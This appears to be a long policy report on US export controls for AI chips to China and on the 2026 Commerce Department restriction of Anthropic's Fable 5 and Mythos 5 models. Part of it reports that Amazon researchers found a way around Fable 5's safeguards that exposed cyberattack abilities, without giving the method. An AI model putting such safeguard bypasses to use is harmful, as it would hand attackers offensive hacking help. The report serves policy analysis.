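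David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI, argued in 2025 that a ban would give Huawei the whole Chinese market and profits it could spend on designing better chips. If Nvidia sold China chips weaker than its best, he said, it would take some of those profits while American companies kept the best chips.

Sales to China also help pay for American research. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025), a report from a Washington think tank that wants few semiconductor controls, models a complete halt to chip trade between the United States and China. In the model, American firms would lose about $77 billion of sales in the first year, and the industry's US research spending would fall by about $14 billion, or 24%. Most of the lost sales would go to firms in South Korea, Europe, Taiwan and Japan, while mainland Chinese firms would gain only $9 billion.

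CSIS's *Collateral Damage* describes a possible "death spiral" in which lower revenue leads to less research, which makes American chips less competitive and lowers revenue further. In 2022, China bought 31.4% of the world's semiconductors and American firms had 53.4% of the Chinese market, so American sales to China made up about a sixth of global chip sales.

Some critics of the controls worry more about conflict with China than about lost revenue. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the controls provoked China to restrict exports of critical minerals, blocked cooperation on AI safety and gave Beijing a new reason to act against Taiwan. It also argues that the companies building China's best models are civilian and have little or no connection to its military.

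### The case against selling

Opponents of sales think that Chinese developers have enough money and engineers but too little compute. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has been the industry's most prominent opponent of these sales. In January 2025, DeepSeek's cheap and capable models convinced many people that chips no longer mattered much. Amodei replied that when training becomes more efficient, companies spend the savings on training better models, so each chip becomes more valuable. The Cairo Review reports that his colleague Jack Clark said DeepSeek might become a closer competitor if it had unlimited compute. In January 2026, Amodei compared selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. The comparison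 is strained, because companies use most AI chips for ordinary products such as chatbots, but it shows how dangerous Amodei expects future models to be.

Chris McGuire, a former State Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia and that the export controls should stay. If he is right, many Chinese buyers cut off by a ban would go without chips rather than buy from Huawei. McGuire was responding to Washington's approval of the H200, the most powerful AI chip it had ever cleared for sale to China. The H200 has 6.7 times the total processing performance of the H20.

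The Institute for Progress (IFP) in Washington made a different argument about the B30A, a proposed Nvidia chip for China that would have been more than 12 times as powerful as the H20. When factories cannot make enough AI chips to meet demand, every chip that goes to China leaves fewer for buyers elsewhere. A shortage also weakens the argument about research funding, because Nvidia can sell American companies the chips it cannot sell to Chinese ones, so a ban costs it much less revenue.

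Both Nvidia and Anthropic have money at stake. Nvidia profits from Chinese sales, while Anthropic competes with Chinese developers for customers and, indirectly, for chips.

### From the H20 ban to the H200 halt

By April 2025, when BIS began requiring a license for the H20, China had imported almost $18 billion worth of these chips, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for inventory and purchase commitments it could no longer use.

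The administration reversed itself in July. China had been withholding rare earth minerals and magnets, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said chip sales had to resume to restart those shipments, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. In August, Nvidia and its American rival AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from Chinese sales of the H20 and AMD's equivalent. Nvidia later told investors that officials expected at least 15% but had not published a rule requiring it.

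The arrangement produced very little money because Beijing discouraged companies from buying the H20. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October 2025, so 15% would have been about $7.5 million.

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the revenue going to the United States. Washington approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Beijing again imposed its own limits. In July 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that Chinese officials would let companies buy some H200s for training models, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total. The officials wanted companies to prioritize Chinese chips for inference (running finished models).

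By November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting for Beijing's approval, according to two people quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000.

On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had stopped shipping US-approved AI chips to China. In the quarter that ended on October 25, Nvidia had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed data center products from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200. Its forecast for the next quarter included no such sales, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Kress did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes Harvey Jones, the new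 chair of Nvidia's board, as saying that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace".

These figures are hard to reconcile. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 H200s, while 600,000 would cost $18 billion. Nvidia may have recorded some of the sales in earlier quarters or not recorded them yet, or the Hong Kong figure may be too high.

The halt does not end Nvidia's business in China. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had reportedly ordered more than 3 million of its RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are weaker and comply with the export rules. At list price, the orders would be worth more than $35 billion, nearly 15 times the quarter's licensed Hopper sales, although Nvidia may not deliver all the cards.

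### How short of chips is China?

Chinese factories cannot come close to replacing Nvidia. Huawei's most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, has roughly half the performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory. According to Epoch AI, without foreign memory, Huawei's output of AI compute could fall from just under 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to around 1% in 2028.

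The gap is also visible in individual data centers. Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center.

Chinese chips are also harder to train on. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* points out that Huawei's chips tend to have many defects and many developers share the supply, so few developers have enough for a very large training run. Using Huawei chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model, according to SemiAnalysis, and DeepSeek still generated most of its models' output on Western hardware.

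Sacks's argument depends on Nvidia taking customers from Huawei. But if a memory shortage limits how many chips Huawei can make, and Chinese companies buy every chip it makes, Nvidia's sales mostly add to China's compute. Competition from Nvidia could still reduce Huawei's prices and profits and keep developers using CUDA. Those effects would take years, whereas a Chinese company can start training on an H200 as soon as it arrives.

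The table compares the main sources of compute. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent because both chips do arithmetic at the same speed, although the H200 has more and faster memory.

| Chips | H100-equivalents | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| H20s imported before the April 2025 ban | About 220,000 | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Chips smuggled into China through 2025 | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) | Epoch AI's model |
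| H200s waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 | About 600,000 | Two people who spoke to Reuters |
| H200s that Beijing might approve | Fewer than 200,000 | The Information, July 2026 |

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies have access to between 1.8 million and 4.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips they rent abroad. Its central estimate of 2.8 million is about 14% of the world total of 20 million. The H200s in Hong Kong would increase China's compute by about a fifth, and the number Beijing was reportedly willing to approve would increase it by about 7%. China would still have far less compute than the United States either way, but a fifth is a large addition for developers who say chips are their main constraint.

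Rented compute is the hardest part to measure because customs officials do not record it. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* starts with the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 through 2025, then subtracts sales to China, sales to companies that do not offer cloud services, and compute set aside for leading American developers. That leaves about 9 million for anyone to rent, which is an upper limit on what Chinese companies could have rented. A tenth of that would be about 900,000 H100-equivalents, more than the median estimate for smuggling.

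### Counting smuggled chips

Epoch AI estimated smuggling in two ways, since a smuggler has to divert a chip from a legitimate supply chain and then find a buyer in China.

For the first estimate, researchers collected allegations of diverted or missing chips from indictments and news reports, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. They then discounted for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, and scaled the result up for undetected cases. They thought investigators and journalists had probably found about a quarter of the smuggling, but allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. Before any discounts, 282,000 would imply a total of about 350,000 at an 80% detection rate and 2.8 million at 10%.

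The second estimate is the number of sellers in China multiplied by the number of chips each might sell. Reporters had found dozens of sellers in 2024, some of whom sold a few hundred chips a year and others thousands. The first method gave a median of about 530,000 and the second about 700,000. The 660,000 in the table combines the two.

Two cases account for nearly 90% of the alleged total. The larger involves Supermicro, an American server maker. The Justice Department indicted several of its employees, accusing them of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a front company that passed them on to China. The indictment gives a dollar figure for the servers that reached China only for April and May 2025, when $510 million worth allegedly arrived. But it also alleges that brokers diverted to China most of the servers the front company ordered for the scheme.

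The other case is Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company. According to news reports cited by Epoch AI, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap of about 50,000 does not prove smuggling, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China. Megaspeed said in December 2025 that there was "no evidence" of such exports.

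Earlier studies reached broadly similar results. CNAS (2025) estimated that smuggled chips made up a median of 10% of the training compute China acquired in 2024, with a range from 1% to 40%. The agreement provides less confirmation than independent estimates would, because Epoch AI adapted part of its model from CNAS's, and ChinaTalk's estimate also built on CNAS's figures.

Trade records provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with smuggling. Differences in how the two countries record goods that pass through Malaysia could also explain part of it.

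High prices are further evidence that smuggling has not ended the shortage. By late October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times its price a year earlier, according to a person quoted by AsiaOne. A server with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which were still under American controls, cost more than 20 million yuan. Beijing's own import limits probably explain some of the increase in the H200's price.

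### Why Chinese models are closer than Chinese chips

Chinese models are much closer to the American frontier than Chinese chips are. On Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by about seven months on average from 2023 through 2025.

Critics see this as evidence that the controls have failed. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), an article from the London think tank Chatham House, argues that developers can make up for weaker hardware with more efficient algorithms. It cites DeepSeek, which improved how its models used memory and trained them partly on synthetic (computer-generated) data.

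DeepSeek is a weaker test of the controls than it appears, because it trained V3 on H800s that Nvidia had sold legally under the first version of the rules. Other Chinese developers have used smuggled or rented chips. Because the controls were this leaky, the models these companies built don't show what they could do without American chips. Chatham House itself accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' compute.

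A lag measured in months also doesn't show how many people a developer can serve. A company might train one excellent model with a few thousand chips and still not have enough to run it for hundreds of millions of users. So a developer can be severely short of compute even when its best model is only slightly behind.

### What the controls cost American suppliers

The most careful study of the cost to American companies is *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), by economists at the Federal Reserve and the University of Massachusetts Amherst. They identified 732 Chinese companies, universities and other institutions that BIS had put on its restriction lists, and used a database of business relationships to find the American companies that supplied them. They then compared these suppliers with companies of similar size in the same industry at the same time.

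When BIS listed a customer, the average supplier's share price fell 2.5% more than expected. The average supplier lost about $857 million in market value, and all affected suppliers together lost $130 billion. Suppliers stopped selling to the listed customers and also dropped some other Chinese customers, probably because they feared those customers would pass on restricted goods. Over the next three years, the suppliers did not find replacement customers in the United States or in friendly countries. Their revenue, profits and employment fell compared with those of similar companies.

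But their capital spending did not fall significantly. CSIS cites this finding to qualify its warning about a death spiral. The finding does not rule out cuts to research, since capital spending mostly covers equipment and buildings.

The study also only partly applies to AI chips. It covers restrictions on named customers, for many kinds of goods, and most of its data come from before the first AI chip rules in October 2022. The suppliers it studied struggled to find new buyers, whereas Nvidia has had more demand than it could meet. Nvidia's annual sales more than tripled in the two years after January 2024, despite its losses in China. ITIF's $77 billion estimate is even less applicable, because ITIF assumed an end to all semiconductor trade with China. Both studies give good reasons to keep controls narrow, but neither shows that Nvidia needs to sell H200s to China to fund its research.

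### Would China have built its own chips anyway?

China was already developing its own AI chips when the United States imposed controls, although people who favor sales often say that the controls pushed it to do so. China's government had made technological self-reliance a national priority in its plan for 2016 to 2020, as Jin and colleagues note. Huawei announced its first Ascend AI chips in 2018, before BIS restricted the company and four years before the general controls on AI chips. The controls may still have accelerated the effort.

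Crosignani and colleagues found good evidence of such an effect in other goods. After BIS listed them, Chinese companies formed relationships with new Chinese suppliers, and their non-American suppliers earned more revenue. For example, listed companies bought more lithography machines from ASML until the Dutch government restricted those sales under American pressure.

The evidence for AI software is weaker. Jin and colleagues measured how often developers copied open-source language model projects to work on them. Around major American policy events, copying rose by 0.143 copies per project each week for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. Chinese researchers also shifted toward methods that need less compute. But ChatGPT appeared only weeks after the October 2022 controls, and interest in language models would have risen quickly in China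 even without them.

Nvidia told investors in 2023 that China had historically provided 20% to 25% of its data center revenue. If Chinese companies had bought a fifth of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, they would own 4 million. ChinaTalk estimates that they can use 2.8 million, including rented chips. This rough comparison probably overstates the effect of export controls, because American companies increased their spending so much after 2022 that China's share might have fallen anyway, and because Beijing itself caused some of the shortage.

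Beijing's response to the H20 and H200 tests Huang's argument. Washington offered American chips twice, and Chinese officials limited purchases both times. Under the reported plan for the H200, developers would train models on Nvidia's chips, which Chinese chips cannot yet match, while Chinese manufacturers would get priority in the growing market for inference. China would get the compute it most needs without becoming as dependent on Nvidia as Huang hoped.

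Large sales of powerful chips therefore seem to do the United States more harm than good as long as Huawei cannot meet Chinese demand. The case for them would be stronger if Huawei made more chips than Chinese companies wanted, because Nvidia's sales would then replace Huawei's instead of adding to them. The case for selling much weaker chips is already stronger, because they give China less compute for each dollar Nvidia earns.

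### How the Megaspeed affair changed policy

Huang resigned on November 12, 2026, after news reports of an affair with a former Megaspeed executive. *The New York Times* had reported that US intelligence agencies believed the executive was passing information to Beijing. MPR News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026) says the Associated Press could not independently confirm the reports of the affair. China denied trying to entrap Huang, and Nvidia said it had "no reason to believe" that anyone had compromised national security or company secrets.

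The FBI was investigating the matter, and Singapore was investigating claims that Megaspeed had illegally shipped chips to China. Megaspeed promised to cooperate and hired an American law firm to count its chips. In mid-November, the allegations about the executive and the chips were still unproven.

The affair still weakened the political case for sales. Four days after Huang resigned, the administration published its rule on foreign data centers that serve Chinese companies. Kate Koren, a former Commerce Department official, told Reuters that Huang had been a key advocate of selling to China as a strategy and that the revelations had called that argument into question, AsiaOne reports. Koren expected the new rule to affect China much more than blacklisting Megaspeed would have.

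The affair probably influenced the timing of the rule more than its content. The House had passed a bill on remote access in January, and Commerce had promised in May 2025 to replace the diffusion rule. While the department delayed, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centers that Chinese AI companies used.

The administration has not settled on a tougher policy. As Trump left to meet Xi in November, he said his advisers were split between those who wanted to be friendly with China and those who wanted "a blowup", and he called both views acceptable. He also said he had no plans to replace Lutnick and would not mind if Huang returned to Nvidia.

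### Charging for permission

The 15% and 25% payments raise a separate question about what an export license is for. Paying the US Treasury does not make a chip safer to sell to China, and if the chip is already safe enough to sell, there is much less security reason to require a license.

A fee could make sense for chips between those extremes. Governments tax other products that harm the public, and Washington could charge more for chips that pose greater risks. The rates are consistent with this, since the more powerful H200 carries the higher one. But a fee based on risk would also depend on who buys the chip and how they use it, whereas both rates are a flat share of the sale or import value.

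American law makes it hard to charge directly for export licenses. The Export Control Reform Act prohibits fees for submitting or processing a license application, and the Constitution prohibits taxes on exports. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a harbor charge on exported goods because it depended on the value of the cargo rather than the services the exporter used. A court might apply the same reasoning to a 15% share of export revenue.

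The H200 arrangement avoids the problem because the 25% payment is an import tariff, which Nvidia pays when the chips pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China. The detour does not change what a Chinese company can do with the chips, but it lets American officials inspect them.

The tariff on $2.4 billion of sales would have been at most about $600 million. That is a small sum for the federal government, but the tariff gives officials a financial reason to approve sales that their security colleagues might oppose.

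Washington allowed H20 sales partly to get rare earths, in addition to payments. Chatham House criticizes both the Biden and Trump administrations for treating advanced chips as a prize to withhold or trade. It says changes in American policy have made planning difficult for partners such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan, whose companies are part of the same supply chain. Washington has asked the Dutch government to give up ASML sales for security reasons. That request is harder to justify when the United States will relax its own controls for a share of the revenue.

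## Can a government restrict exports of an AI model?

Export controls on chips apply to physical goods that must be shipped, but an AI model is a computer file. Its developer can supply it to foreign customers in two ways. The developer can hand over the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone with enough computing power can run a copy. Or it can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, in which case customers send requests over the internet and receive answers without seeing the weights or the code.

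The first American attempt to control models covered only weights. Under the diffusion rule of January 2025, companies would have needed a license to export the weights of models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, according to JD Supra. Ten thousand H100s would take about four months to perform that many operations, even at their full 16-bit speed. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the control by saying that a thief could copy stolen weights and send them anywhere in the world instantly. The rule exempted open-weight models and put no new limits on access over the internet, so a customer in Brazil could have kept using a model whose weights stayed in Virginia. It could still have affected developers that sell only access, because they may need to store copies of their models abroad to serve foreign customers well.

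BIS never enforced the rule, and it repealed the controls on weights in November 2026. By then, the Commerce Department had tried the opposite approach by restricting access.

### The order against Anthropic

On June 2, 2026, President Trump ordered officials to develop classified tests of how well advanced AI models can carry out cyberattacks. Under the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." Officials had 60 days to design a voluntary program for these models. Developers that joined would give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. This part of the order did not authorize anyone to require a license for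 releasing a model.

A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic sold Fable to the public with strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organizations, for defending computer systems against hackers.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company needed a license to give any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to either model. This included its own employees in California who were not US citizens or permanent residents. Lutnick threatened criminal charges in the letter, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality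 in real time, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

The government worried that anyone who got past Fable's safeguards could use the hacking abilities of Mythos. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. A hostile intelligence service with an ordinary Fable subscription might therefore gain a powerful weapon against banks or power grids. Officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who found a way around some of the safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, as saying that the method enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon." By Sacks's account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after the company refused. Amazon owns part of Anthropic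 and sells it computing power, so it had reasons not to exaggerate the danger, although it also develops competing models.

Anthropic disputed the danger in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials had presented their evidence only verbally. The company said the method had revealed a few minor, known software flaws that other public models could find. Before the launch, Anthropic, the US and British governments and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards, and nobody had found a method that unlocked its hacking abilities broadly. Anthropic argued that no developer can prevent every narrow failure, so applying the same standard to the whole industry would stop nearly all new releases.

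After more testing, Anthropic reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also gotten Fable to show how an attacker could exploit one of them. Every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its own older Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot. If these results are right, the shutdown denied hostile hackers only what they could get elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, and the government's letter gave outsiders no evidence to check it against. Anthropic's tests also covered only what one method had exposed, and officials had to consider what the next one might expose.

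Because the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, some observers suspected that the government was singling the company out. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* notes that Commerce had not explained why it restricted Anthropic's models and not those of other American developers. In a June 18 letter to Lutnick, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked whether the department had tested all models against the same standard and whether it had consulted other agencies, as they believed the law required (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). S&P Global (2026) reported that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House hearing in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one.

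The government lifted the restrictions in two steps. On June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organizations, including their foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time," according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained restricted. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because the government could vet its few users but not Fable's users around the world.

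On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless programming requests. The company promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models, tell them about serious failures of its safeguards and set aside computing power for government tests. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result "a fragile truce." Some of the promises continued work that Anthropic was already doing with the government, but after the shutdown it had much more reason to agree to the kind of cooperation that the June 2 order had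 described as voluntary.

### Is access to a model an export?

Lutnick's letter gave two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first was a section of the Export Control Reform Act that lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The second was a BIS regulation that lets officials require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia.

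Mayer Brown thinks that public information about the models' hacking abilities supported the concern about foreign intelligence agencies. But the regulation applies to particular countries, while the letter covered every foreign person, including Canadians. Commerce could answer that spies can open accounts in any country, so a ban limited to China and Russia would be easy to evade. Rozenshtein points out that this argument depends on Fable's safeguards being inadequate, which was the fact in dispute.

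The letter also relied on the assumption that giving someone access to a model is an export. BIS had said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, and those opinions were still on its website in June 2026. The Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote access, had passed the House but was not yet law. Mayer Brown takes the bill as evidence that BIS did not already have this authority. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that officials may already have.

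It is also unclear whether giving foreigners inside the United States access to a model counts as an export. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that BIS said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal how the technology works. Fable's users see only its answers, so their access may not count as a release either.

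According to the essay, giving a person access to the weights is probably a release. The letter's legal basis was therefore strongest for any of Anthropic's foreign engineers who worked directly with the weights. Rozenshtein warns that restricting these employees could shut out some of the people needed to fix the model, and would eventually make it harder for American companies to recruit abroad. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues that such a ban excludes most of the leading developers' engineers, because up to 70% of their technical staff were born abroad. That overstates the effect, because many people born abroad are now US citizens or permanent residents.

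Another theory is that a model's individual answers could be exports. US regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use an item, so an answer explaining how to build a controlled hacking tool might qualify. But Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole and named no controlled item they could help someone build.

Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington on June 23, asking a judge to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). Congress has ruled out the usual grounds for challenging export controls, but Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the law. The company also argued that the model and its answers were informational materials, which another law protects from some economic sanctions.

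Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, so no judge decided whether access to a model is an export. According to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), one of Legion's lawyers warned that every company building on American AI still faced "the same threat of arbitrary disruption." Officials could use the same legal reasoning again. BIS restricted remote use of advanced chips in November, but that regulated the chips and left the question open for models.

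### The staged release of GPT-5.6

The government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to DW. Mayer Brown quotes a June 26 announcement by an unnamed developer, apparently OpenAI, that it was starting with a "small group of trusted partners" and had told the government who they were. The developer called this a short-term step and expected a broader release within weeks. Axios reports that OpenAI said the government's reviews were unsustainable.

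A staged release gives the organizations that run power grids, banks and other essential systems a chance to find and fix flaws before attackers can use the same model. It does not depend on a legal theory of exports, and a developer does not have to sort its users by nationality. The main drawbacks are delay for everyone else and a commercial advantage for the companies chosen to get access first. Foreign defenders may also have to wait, even in allied countries that face the same attackers.

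OpenAI did not need a license, but it may have had little choice about complying with the government's request. Two weeks earlier, Lutnick had ordered its closest competitor to cut off foreign users immediately, so OpenAI's managers had good reason to fear the consequences of refusing. The June 2 order limited early government access under the voluntary program to 30 days, but a request made outside that program has no time limit unless officials agree to one.

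### Copying a model through its answers

A developer that never shares its weights can still lose some of their value through distillation. A competitor sends the developer's model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. Anthropic has often warned that foreign developers such as DeepSeek have done this with its models, as Harvard Law Review notes.

Commerce's best argument for treating access to a model as an export is that a customer might use distillation to extract some of the technology from the model's answers. The essay rejects this argument by comparing models to ordinary software. Programmers write source code and convert it into object code, which computers run but people can hardly read. An expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from the object code, with difficulty. But under BIS rules, giving object code to a foreigner in the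 United States is not a deemed export. If the possibility of reconstruction does not make sharing object code a release of source code, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make giving access to a model a release of the model.

Even if Commerce won the legal argument, a ban on all foreign users would be a poor way to stop distillation. It would cut off millions of people who aren't trying to copy the model, while a competitor could still collect answers through an American intermediary. Developers can limit copying more precisely by looking for accounts that send unusual numbers of similar questions and by refusing to serve competitors. Anthropic's ban on customers controlled from China was partly meant to limit copying. These measures won't catch everyone, but they let ordinary foreign customers keep using the model.

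### Do controls on models protect security?

Controls on a model protect security only if it can do something dangerous that other available models can't. Woodward and Rogoyski report a July 2026 test by the British and American governments which suggests that the best closed models meet this condition. The test compared leading closed models with Kimi K3, a new open-weight model from Moonshot. On 41 tasks based on recent flaws in the software that browsers use to run web pages, the most capable closed models achieved the most serious kind of attack about 20 times on average, while Kimi K3 never did. In a simulated break-in to a corporate network, Kimi K3 succeeded in one attempt out of ten, and the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven.

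The testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards, so their results show what the models could do for an attacker if the safeguards failed completely. Officials had this danger in mind in June, though it does not match Anthropic's account of what happened. The results therefore support strict limits on a model like Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, but do not show that closing Fable 5 to the public was necessary.

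Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that such controls fail because software spreads. Developers in other countries build similar models, and once they publish the weights, Washington cannot recall them. Kimi K3 scored 32% on the browser tasks, compared with 24% for the previous best open-weight model, and its own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The lead testers measured in July may not last long. But delaying hostile hackers by even a few months is useful if defenders spend that time repairing their systems. Cutting defenders off from the same model wastes part of the delay, as the June order did for two weeks when it also took Mythos 5 away from the organizations using it for defense.

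The third argument is that controls drive customers to Chinese models. The day after the shutdown, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which any company could download and run on its own computers, and advertised it as available across borders. Graylin and Rosenwasser say the timing was no coincidence. They also report that on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, Chinese open-weight models grew from less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026.

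The shutdown cannot explain most of that growth, which started long before June. Z.ai could not have trained a leading model in a day, although it could have changed the release date or the advertising. OpenRouter's customers are unusually willing to switch models, and its figures count text processed, not money spent. Chinese AI firms still earned far less than American ones in October 2026. Anthropic's revenue in the three months after the shutdown was about twelve times what it had been a year earlier, so customers did not leave in large numbers, though the company might have earned more without the order.

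The greater risk is that customers will keep using American models but stop relying on them for essential work. A hospital or ministry that lost Fable 5 without warning has good reason to keep a downloaded model as a backup, even if it is less capable. It may also hesitate to build its next system around a model that Washington can switch off.

Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent, fair process that is set out in law and based on technical facts. Rozenshtein also thinks Congress should write such a law if the government wants to treat frontier models as national security assets. Published criteria and a chance to fix problems first would make sudden shutdowns less likely and let officials act against a dangerous model without stretching the meaning of "export." Foreign customers would still depend on Washington's decisions, but they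 would have some warning of them.

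## How far can Washington direct or own AI firms?

The Commerce Department cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, but forcing a company to supply something is harder than stopping it from selling. Officials can buy from the company or its competitors, insist on certain contract terms, blacklist a company that refuses them, or order it to deliver. The government can go further by taking shares in the company or taking it over completely. By December 2026, it had blacklisted one of the leading American AI developers and threatened to compel it to deliver, but owned no stake in any of them.

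### Buying and contract terms

The Pentagon has less influence as a customer than its size suggests. In July 2025, it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Even if it had spent the full amount, $100 million a year would have been only about 0.15% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

Officials can seek more control over AI firms through contract terms. Developers usually require customers to accept a usage policy that rules out certain uses of a model. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Such a clause lets the military use a model for anything the law allows and prevents the developer from adding its own limits.

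Anthropic had been arguing with the Pentagon about this since the previous fall. Defense and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024, and its usage policy for the military already allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. Pentagon officials now wanted every remaining restriction removed. Anthropic gave up most of them but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could identify a target and launch a strike on its own.

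The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each refusal. On weapons, he wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough and that a mistake could be very serious. On surveillance, he objected that legislators had written the law before AI changed what was possible. For example, American agencies can buy commercial records of people's movements without a warrant, and an "any lawful use" clause would let them use a model to combine millions of those records into detailed profiles.

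The Pentagon's best argument was that Congress and elected officials should decide how the military fights because they are accountable for it, unlike a company's managers. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, also said that Anthropic had suggested in December 2025 that the military call the company in real time to request an exception. A commander under attack would hardly have time to wait for an answer. But the Pentagon could avoid the problem by using another supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch.

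### The supply-chain designation

On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses." If it refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Amodei refused publicly on February 26.

The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, the ban would have forced Amazon and Google to choose between their military contracts and one of their largest customers. Government lawyers later conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to impose it.

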